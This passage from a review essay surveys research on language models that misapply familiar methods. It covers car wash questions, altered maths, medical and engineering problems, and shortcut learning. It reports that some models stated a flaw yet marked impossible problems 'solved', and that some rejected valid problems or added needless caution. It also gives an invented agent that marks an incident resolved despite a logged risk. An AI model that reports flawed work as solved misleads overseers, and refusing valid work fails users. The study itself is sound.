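Several researchers have tried to fix these errors by changing the instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each set of instructions. The most useful addition was STAR, a method for answering job interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result in that order.

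| Instructions | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 30% |
| Adviser, plus STAR | 85% |
| Adviser, plus STAR and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

Telling the model that the car was parked in the driveway helped much less than having it name the task before answering. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and in terms of the person in the three failures. This fits the idea that the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it in time. Similarly, when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of trials with no added instructions, although that question gives a strong hint.

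The benefit did not hold in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. When Jo placed the same STAR instructions inside an interview coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

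Jo argues that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it reasoned. In one separate test, it began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, identified that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but the longer prompt also had the model play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Jo did not remove these instructions one at a time to see which caused the failures.

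Neither of Jo's experiments included a question where walking was right, so they can't distinguish a prompt that makes the model notice the condition from one that makes it recommend driving more often. Li and colleagues tested this with CORE-100. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions needed for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Before collecting the results, they registered a plan to compare selectivity with and without each instruction, 12 comparisons in all.

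Only one of the 12 estimates showed a reliable improvement after correcting for the number of comparisons, with breaking down the goal raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Six of the estimates were negative. Three of the four models already scored above 0.9 on pA, which left little room for improvement overall, but GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the presence questions. Listing the necessary conditions should have been especially useful there, but it raised the model's overall pA by only 0.004, compared with 0.049 for pR.

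A fourth instruction had an even worse effect. It told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, and Li and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it revealed too much about the test. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's pA hardly changed, but its pR rose by 0.31, cutting its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. This effect would not have been visible without the second half of each pair.

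The instruction to list conditions had looked much better on HOB, where it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%, with gains both where the condition applied and where it didn't. Llama 4 Scout's score also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on the basic questions with a hidden condition fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The two tests differ in their questions, answer format and grading, so it is unclear why GPT-5.4 improved on only one of them. Jo's result may still hold for the car wash question and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the four models, but it doesn't establish a general remedy.

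Stating the condition outright worked better. In CORE-100, adding a clause saying, for example, that the couch is too heavy to carry raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-5.4's from 92% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's fabric cover, made almost no difference. However, users can state the condition only if they have already noticed it, and then they may not need the advice.

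### Unused knowledge and newer models

If stating a condition helps, models may already have learned what follows from it but fail to apply that knowledge. Wu, Xue and colleagues explored this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), using 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out as described. Each request includes several numbers that invite a calculation. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker will need to move 300 kg of sand using an open funnel and what the trips will cost, even though the sand would run straight out of the funnel.

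Among 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining to make the plan 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and the weakest model 8.8%. Wu and colleagues revised the requests until they fooled strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so these rates are more useful for comparing requests than for estimating how often models fail in everyday use. The more numbers a request contained, the less often models avoided the trap, much as a stronger distance cue lowered accuracy on HOB.

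Wu and colleagues also asked four of the models directly whether the impossible step was possible, and the models correctly rejected it more than 90% of the time. But this follow-up covered only cases where the model had noticed the problem in its first answer and carried on anyway. It doesn't show that models also knew the step was impossible when they failed to mention any problem, which was the most common outcome for several of them. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) examines models' internal activity and attributes the failure to the route by which information about a condition reaches the answer.

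Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check first whether the tools and materials could do the job raised GLM-5.1's success rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. However, every request in the test was impossible, so a model that had merely become more likely to refuse would also have improved. The prompt still needs testing on similar requests that can be carried out.

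Newer models have had mixed results on the car wash question itself. In May 2026, *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, tested it in consumer chat apps with the distance set at 100 feet. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 recommended walking with extended thinking turned off and driving with it turned on, while GPT-5.4 recommended walking either way. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended driving. Grok 4.3 failed in its default mode, which adjusts how long it thinks, but passed in its fast and expert modes. These were single runs, so some differences may be due to chance.

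An earlier run with DeepSeek R1 failed differently. The model reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to walking. It seems to have been misled by a pattern from trick questions, where the obvious answer is usually wrong, rather than one from ordinary short trips. When chorrocks repeated the test in May, the model still called the question a riddle but recommended driving.

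A correct answer to the original question is now weak evidence that a model notices hidden conditions. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says models now get it right because they have learned the answer from online discussions. A model that has learned only to associate "drive" with car washes should also recommend driving there to buy a gift card, even though that doesn't require the car. But this association can't explain most of the unnecessary caution on CORE-100. When no presence condition applied, models acted as if one did 19% of the time. The rate was 21 to 28% for the other kinds of condition, which have little to do with the viral question.

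## Altered problems in mathematics, medicine and engineering

Car wash questions make good tests because anyone can see that the car has to be there, but models do much of their useful work on problems that take specialist training to solve. They may misapply fewer solutions to these problems, because textbooks that teach a formula usually say when it holds, whereas hardly anyone writes down that a car must be present to be washed. But professional problems also come in standard forms, and a model that has seen thousands of problems of one form has practiced one method many times.

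### Competition problems with a broken method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics edited each problem in two ways. The simple edit keeps the original method valid, usually by changing numbers that don't affect it. The hard edit changes the text about as little, but the original method no longer works. Both edits change the answer, so repeating the original answer is always marked wrong.

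| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard versions of the problems than on the originals. The simple versions control for the effect of editing a problem at all. OpenAI's o1-mini did as well on them as on the originals, so remembering answers alone doesn't explain its drop of about 16 points on the hard versions.

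One original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to choose three people, 10 are groups of neighbours, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the chance is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third, so the second presenter must be in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick the three presenters in order. Any of the ten people could be second, and that person's two neighbours could present in either order, which gives 20 arrangements and a chance of 20/720 = 1/36.

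Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred that all three presenters must sit together, but then used the calculation from the original problem and answered 1/12. Three neighbours can present in six orders, and only two of these put the middle person second, so the answer was three times the correct value. But when Huang and colleagues repeated the question 20 times, the model answered correctly half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

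The overall drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often models misapply methods, because Huang and colleagues asked for hard versions that require more advanced skills. Some edits raise the degree of a polynomial, and others make a number so large that listing every case is no longer feasible. A model that detected every change and never reused an old method would still score lower. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes the same objection. The unpuzzles avoid this problem because their edits made the puzzles easier. Huang and colleagues' study lacks a control set of problems that are as difficult as the hard versions but don't resemble any well-known original.

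Huang and colleagues partly made up for this by reading 20 errors per model by hand, focusing on problems where the model had solved the original or the simple version but failed the hard one. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. The rest were ordinary mistakes, such as algebra slips or missed cases. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. If 40% is right, misapplied methods account for about 22 of the 56 problems that o1-mini failed in this way, or 8% of the whole set.

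Some of these errors were unrelated to difficulty. One original problem was to find all the integers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changed the equation and required only the smallest integer. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but gave both solutions, 10 and 13. It answered correctly in the other 15.

Searching for wrong answers that match the original problem's answer would be quicker than reading them all, but it would miss many misapplied methods. Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on the hard versions matched in this way. An old method applied to new numbers usually gives a new answer, so the old answer is a less useful sign of misapplication in mathematics than in riddles.

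### Showing the model the original solution

Huang and colleagues used text-comparison software to search the 279 original problems. The software ranked the matching original first for almost every hard version, nearly as reliably as for the simple versions. A system that looked up past solutions this way would therefore find the old method whether or not it still worked. To see what effect this would have, the researchers put the original problem and its solution into the model's input as a worked example.

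| Model | Simple edit: without, with example | Hard edit: without, with example | Hard problems newly right | Hard problems newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0%, 95.0% | 78.5%, 78.5% | 24 | 24 |
| o1-preview | 87.8%, 91.4% | 72.4%, 74.2% | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0%, 77.1% | 39.4%, 43.0% | 41 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4%, 83.2% | 38.7%, 49.5% | 57 | 27 |

On the simple versions, where the method still worked, the example helped most models a lot. On the hard versions, it helped with some problems and hurt with others. For o1-mini, the gains and losses cancelled out exactly, so someone comparing only total scores would have concluded that the example had no effect.

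Huang and colleagues attribute the newly wrong answers to a misleading effect of the example. Some of these answers would probably have changed on any second attempt, since Claude's answers to the round-table problem varied between identical runs. Repeating the test without the example would show how many.

The original solution was also a better example than a solution to a random problem from the same branch of mathematics. On the hard versions, o1-mini scored 78.5% with the original solution and 76.0% with a random one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.5% and 40.9%. Only one of the 15 models compared did better with the random example. A method that no longer works as a whole can still contain useful steps, as Holyoak and Koh argued about the doctor with only one ray source.

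### Medical questions that punish a reflex

Doctors learn to react quickly to certain cues. For example, if a patient who takes blood thinners becomes drowsy, they worry about bleeding in the brain and order a scan. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents M-ARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which such a reflex gives the wrong answer. The researchers designed the questions to induce the kind of mental set that Luchins found in people.

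In one question, the drowsy patient on blood thinners was born without a brain and so can't have a brain bleed. The right choice is to gather more information instead of ordering the scan. Other questions put a test result near the usual threshold for treatment, then describe a patient to whom that threshold doesn't apply. Just over half of the questions include the option of seeking more information. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

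Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek R1 at 52%, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. One question involves an amputation and a doubtful blood pressure reading. o1 chose the standard response, measuring again, and explained that a specialised cuff could take the reading on the patient's forehead. No such cuff exists. The model seems to have invented a fact that would make the familiar procedure possible, so its answer contains both a misapplied solution and a hallucination.

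Kim and colleagues measured the models' confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days, and checking how often the answers agreed. The answers agreed much more often than the models' accuracy justified, and smaller models were the most overconfident. Mental set should produce this pattern, because a model that reacts to the same cue each time will repeat the same wrong answer. Checking whether repeated runs agree is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of error.

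Because the scenarios are odd, it is also unclear whether the answer key is right. Most of the physicians gave the wrong answer on 20 of the 100 questions. DeepSeek R1 was right in at least 11 of 15 runs on nine of these questions and in at most 4 runs on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that ambiguous or wrongly keyed questions would have produced less consistent results across runs. This holds for ambiguous questions, but a wrong key would make a good model look consistently wrong. They also inspected the eight questions that both R1 and most physicians missed and found no systematic flaws, which is better evidence that the key is right.

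M-ARC has no matching questions in which the habitual answer is correct, so a model that fails the question about the missing brain might be misapplying a habit or might just be bad at medicine. A model could also gain marks by asking for more information whenever possible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that although physicians checked the content of the questions, nobody has yet established that the questions measure mental set.

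### Two medical follow-ups from 2026

In January 2026, much of the same team tested newer models on the same questions (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*). Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast also did about as well as the physicians. On the questions that most physicians missed, Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%. GPT-5.1 no longer made the blood pressure mistake.

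Only five physicians took the test, and the true average for physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%, so the result doesn't show that Claude does better than doctors. The questions were also public before the retest, so they may have been in some models' training data. But the models that reasoned at length did much better than those that didn't, which fits the idea that longer reasoning helps models identify the decisive fact.

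Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, got a much less encouraging result in the same month with 5,383 minimal pairs of patient descriptions. Each pair has a control case and a trap case. The trap case changes only the symptoms that distinguish the control's disease from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes the right diagnosis. The trap rate is the share of correctly diagnosed control cases whose diagnosis the model repeated for the matching trap case.

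| Model | Control cases solved | Both cases solved | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |

When GPT-5 solved a control case, it kept the old diagnosis for the matching trap case 52% of the time, found the new one 29% of the time and gave another wrong diagnosis the remaining 19% of the time. In just over a third of its errors, it never mentioned the decisive symptoms. In the others, it mentioned them but either didn't analyze them enough or explained them away.

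Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on M-ARC but had one of the highest trap rates in MedEinst. Part of the reason is that a missing brain, as in M-ARC, rules out bleeding completely, while most symptoms only make one disease more likely than another. Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose control cases in which the right diagnosis and its rival were almost equally probable. The models solved only about half of these, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky. A model with a fixed preference for one disease over its rival would also solve the control case and fail the trap case, without carrying anything over between them.

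A language model wrote the trap cases, and a panel of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them. Each panel member saw the edited case with the intended diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues kept the pair only if at least two accepted the diagnosis. GPT-5, Gemini or both therefore accepted each pair in the test, yet both models usually failed to reach the new diagnosis unaided, which is harder than agreeing with a suggested one. Four physicians also judged 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs valid, but they too assessed the intended diagnoses. Testing physicians on the cases without help would show whether the new symptoms are as decisive as Chen and colleagues intended.

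Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have stronger expectations. GPT-5 had a higher trap rate than most of the other models, but it also solved both cases of a pair more often than any other model working alone. The researchers then built an agent that looks for evidence to distinguish the candidate diagnoses. The agent raised the share of control cases that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved from 40.3% to 69.5%, but lowered its trap rate only from 43.5% to 33.8%. The agent had also stored experience from training cases in the same collection, so part of the gain may come from practice.

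### Impossible engineering problems

The usual way to calculate how much a beam stays bent after a heavy load is removed assumes that the beam didn't collapse. If the load was large enough to collapse it, the calculation still produces a number, but the result is meaningless. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models in late September on 30 pairs of mechanics problems of this kind. One problem in each pair is valid, and the other changes a single value or assumption so that the situation can't exist.

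In one pair, a beam 7.8 metres long rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. A heavy load near the right end lifts the left end by 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a gauge at the left end shows this upward movement. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the left end 2.84 mm lower than before, which contradicts the rest of the problem.

Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. The prompt contained no warning that a problem might be flawed, but every reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it contained no answer.

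| Model (30 pairs each) | Valid versions solved | Valid versions rejected | Flawed versions rejected | Flaw stated but problem not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 1 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
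| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 0 | 23 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Solving a problem and rejecting its impossible version are partly separate skills. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25 valid versions but rejected only 5 of the 25 matching flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved fewer valid versions and rejected almost every flawed one. Testing valid versions too is necessary because a model may reject problems for reasons unrelated to their flaws. GPT-OSS-120B rejected more valid problems than flawed ones, and the only reason it gave was that the calculations were too hard to do by hand.

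The models handled the false gauge reading in the beam problem in four ways. GPT-6 Astra calculated that the left end must lift, pointed out that this contradicted the reading, and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but ignored the gauge, solved the rest of the problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on the reading without questioning it.

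Yang and Wang also set 25 valid problems that had no flawed versions. Each combines two kinds of behaviour that textbook shortcuts treat separately. In one example, a curved strip snaps through to the other side when someone presses on its middle. A shortcut that assumes the strip bends in a single simple shape predicts the force needed to within 0.3% but is wrong by 68% about the bending at the clamped ends, so checking only the force would suggest that the method worked.

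In their main text, Yang and Wang describe the wrong answers of mid-ranked models as mostly recognisable textbook shortcuts. Their detailed counts support this only for Claude Sonnet 5, where 7 of 12 wrong answers matched a known shortcut. Claude Opus 4.8 had one such answer among 6 mistakes, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had one among 8. Sonnet 5 is also an unrepresentative example, since Yang and Wang chose the types of problem partly because it had failed practice versions of them.

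### Noticing a flaw without reporting it

Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems, although they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 replies, the model answered a corrected version of the problem but still reported the original as "solved". In the other, Opus 5 gave a number that fits no possible state of the beam in the problem.

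Eight of the 12 replies concerned a beam with a false gauge reading, where a human engineer might also decide to ignore the gauge. Someone who reads the whole reply gets a warning and a sensible answer, but a program that reads only the status would treat the problem as solved. In 5 of the 11 corrected answers, the correction appeared only in the surrounding prose and not in the structured data that a program would use. The agent in the invented example would be doing something similar if it wrote in its log that the contract service might hold unsaved work, then restarted the service and marked the incident as resolved.

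Claude Opus 4.8 had a more serious version of the problem. It stated the flaw in 8 of the 23 problems it failed to reject, but in 5 of those it then gave numbers for the impossible situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same kind of mistake with the boat in the unpuzzles.

The choice of statuses may partly explain this. A model that has corrected a problem and solved the corrected version has no accurate option, because "cannot solve" isn't quite true either. Yang and Wang therefore retested four Claude models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and added fields for the type of defect and the reason.

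| Model | Flawed versions rejected: old, new format | Valid versions solved: old, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12, 30 | 28, 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9, 30 | 24, 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27, 30 | 29, 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0, 15 | 11, 7 |

The new format probably helped models notice flaws as well as report them. When Opus 4.8 failed to reject a flawed problem in its first run, it had usually not mentioned the flaw at all, yet with the new format it rejected every flawed problem. Seeing a list of possible defects may have prompted it to look for them. However, three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new format.

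*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) calls the general pattern a "know–act gap" and tests for it by asking faulty scientific questions without hinting at a fault. Whether a model notices a flaw may also depend on whether the flaw prevents the calculation. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model was asked for the total price of 14 items without being given the unit price. It replied that it couldn't determine the total when the question added only that the seller was born in Ohio, but when the question instead added a made-up price of $3, it answered $42 without comment.

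A user who writes "given that" may want the model to assume the price, so this example isn't clearly a mistake. In other tasks from the same study, however, models sometimes falsely said that a passage stated the invented fact. Most of the flaws Yang and Wang examine are false numbers, which let a model finish the usual method, whereas a missing number would stop it.

### How far newer models have improved

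The engineering results suggest large gains between generations, but the differences between individual models are uncertain. In the first round, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 flawed problems and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7. Opus 5 rejected 26 and 29 in two more runs, but only 12 in the retest with the same prompt, three more than Opus 4.8. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its behaviour varies that much. Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead over Sonnet 5 held up better, although a usage limit cut the retest of Sonnet 5 short.

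In mathematics, the MATH-Perturb scores come from 2024 models that are now far out of date. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presented competition problems in 13 unusual text formats and found that GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while open-weight models lost much more. But the original method still works on all of these problems, so they resemble MATH-Perturb's simple edits more than its hard ones. A model that reads a scrambled problem correctly can still use a method whose conditions don't hold.

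In their remaining errors on the 30 engineering pairs, the best models compared the familiar method with the facts and found the conflict, but still reported the problem as "solved", so these errors are not blind recall. In the first round, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 each identified all 30 flaws, counting both the problems they rejected and those where they stated the flaw but reported "solved". Two AI models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, classified the replies without knowing which model had written each one, so Sonnet 5.5 judged some of its own. Numerical checks supported most of their judgements about the corrected answers, but no human expert has reviewed the classification.

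The same models checked easier problems less carefully. Yang and Wang also tested 20 pairs of standard textbook problems on a single topic, with flaws such as missing data or a false assumption. The seven models that were best at the harder problems failed to reject 43 of 140 flawed versions, and in 25 of those replies they neither checked nor mentioned the flaw. That never happened on the harder pairs. Models may check less when a problem looks routine, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the two sets also contain different kinds of flaw. When instructed to check for flaws and given a "flawed" status to choose, the same seven models rejected 135 of the 140 instead of 97, so they could find most of the flaws they had missed.

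## How training and context favour surface cues

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, so a distinction has little effect on what the network learns if missing it rarely causes an error. Suppose an agent learns from 1,000 past incidents whether to restart a slow service at once or save its contents first. The right choice depends on whether the service holds unsaved work. But the colour of the alert also matched the right choice in 950 of the incidents, with amber for services that were safe to restart and red for those that were not.

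An agent that looks only at the colour gets 95% of these incidents right. Choosing at random would produce about 500 mistakes, so learning the colour removes 450 of them, and learning about unsaved work would remove only 50 more. If new software then colours the alerts differently, and the colour matches the right choice only 20% of the time, an agent that still follows the colour does worse than choosing at random.

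Language models are usually trained on how much probability they give the right answer, not just on whether they choose it. The penalty for each answer is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A model that gives each choice 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. One that gives 95% to the choice the colour suggests has an average penalty of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.20. Relying on the colour therefore removes 71% of the penalty, but the model can still reduce the other 29% by learning about unsaved work. This makes a shortcut likely but not inevitable, and much depends on how much harder the real condition is to learn than the colour. A large network can also remove the rest of the penalty by memorising the 50 exceptions, which teaches it nothing about new cases.

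Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a "shortcut" as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. When the shapes moved to other corners, the network did no better than chance, because it had learned the positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fitted the training pictures equally well, and they would also fit new test pictures of the same kind.

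This also happens with real data. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail to recognise them on a beach. A system for detecting pneumonia did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

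Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets remove such cues. The colour rule, for example, still scores 95% with ten times as many incidents if the alerts stay the same.

### Language models that matched words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a cue of almost exactly this strength in a standard language task, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right just by noticing that the second sentence reuses words from the first. McCoy and colleagues counted how often three such rules held in MNLI, a widely used training set. They then tested several models, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, on new examples in which the rules failed half the time.

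| Rule: the first sentence implies… | Example where the rule fails | Training cases for and against | BERT's accuracy where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 and 261 (89% for) | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 (95% for) | 4% |
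| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 (95% for) | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the standard test, and 95% or more on the new examples where the rules gave the right answer. Guessing would have scored 50% on the examples where the rules gave the wrong answer.

The evidence against the rules was even weaker than the percentages indicate. MNLI has 392,702 training examples, and only 261 of them, about one in 1,500, contradict the broadest rule. Getting all 261 wrong would barely lower a model's training score. About half of them contain a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get those right by learning a second shortcut, based on negation.

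BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since other research had found that it could tell subjects from objects well enough to match verbs to their subjects. Yet it scored 0% on sentence pairs that only swapped the subject and object. People made different mistakes. Paid online participants did about equally well whether or not the rules gave the right answer. They averaged 76%, and linguists averaged 97%.

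When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same kinds as those in their test, about 8% more data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in every category. Methods that don't add such examples have worked less well. *UNMASK* (2026) compares several methods on the same test. With ordinary training, BERT scored only 1 to 10% on cases where the rules failed, and the best method that preserved its accuracy elsewhere reached 19 to 55%. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same method, so the data alone did not determine which rule a network learned.

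Newer models also get some answers right on these tests without the information they should need. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 49% of its above-chance score on MNLI after researchers removed the nouns, and 64% after they removed the verbs. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% and 60%. However, the remaining words may support a sensible guess, or the models may remember the published examples. A model that can answer from fragments may also still use the rest of the sentence when it is given the complete version.

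### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Grammar can become a surface cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, suspected that language models learn to link sentence patterns with subject areas. In their opening example, a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

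In a controlled experiment, researchers trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The researchers then tested the models on the same pairs in the original pattern, in a pattern from another subject, and in the original pattern with key words replaced by their opposites.

| Size of model (parameters) | Original pattern | Another subject's pattern | Original pattern, opposite wording |
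|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The models learned to use the patterns, and the largest one relied on them as much as the smallest. But the patterns were the only part of the sentence that indicated which fact to supply. One says that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, and the pattern for artistic genres is just as vague. Shaib and colleagues chose neutral wording to remove other clues, but someone reading about a place in the genre pattern couldn't know that the answer should be a country, so it was reasonable to use the pattern. The opposite wording has a similar problem, since it leaves no correct answer for the model to prefer. The experiment shows that training can create this kind of cue, but not that the cue overrides a clear question.

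A second test used existing models and ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a message is positive or negative. For each message, Shaib and colleagues called a pattern familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if it didn't. After they replaced some words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with the familiar patterns and 36% with the unfamiliar ones. But part of this gap comes from the sorting itself, because a model that fails with one wording will usually fail with a nearly identical one, whatever the reason. Shaib and colleagues also note that they don't know whether GPT-4o trained on these tasks, and they tested no reasoning models.

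### Relations that models encode but do not apply

BERT appears to hold information about subjects and objects, so networks may have the right information but fail to use it. Some researchers investigate this by examining activity in the layers between a network's input and output.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) describes an attempt to separate factual recall from reasoning in the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral model families. Disabling parts of the network associated with recall lowered factual precision by up to 15% and left reasoning intact. Disabling parts associated with reasoning lowered performance on multi-step problems by a similar amount. If the two are partly separate, a model could recall a familiar answer without the reasoning that would reject it. But recalling a fact is simpler than recalling a method, and drops of this size leave most of both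 abilities in place.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied more directly how models use a relation. They asked three models to complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to…", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept an analogy only if the model knew who had written each book and could not complete the phrase without the first pair. This ruled out missing knowledge and simple association as causes of failure.

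They then decoded what the model's internal activity at each word represented. When the model answered correctly, the activity at "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" usually contained the relation "author of" in the middle and upper layers. When it answered wrongly, the activity often lacked that relation but still contained information about the individual names.

Lee and colleagues tried to repair the failures in two further tests. First, they replaced the opening pair with another pair with the same relation that had previously led to a correct answer. If this did not help, they copied the internal activity from the second name into the word "as", which links the two halves.

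| Model | Failures fixed by a new first pair | Remaining failures fixed by copying activity | Failures fixed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 38% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% | 31% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 26% | 50% |

The new pair helped when the model had failed to extract the relation. Copying the activity helped when the relation had apparently formed but did not reach where the model needed it. Lee and colleagues conclude that both encoding a relation and applying it are bottlenecks. The size of the bottleneck in applying it is uncertain, because they reported the combination of layers that worked best, and some answers might have changed after any interference. Between 38% and 50% of the failures persisted whichever repair was used.

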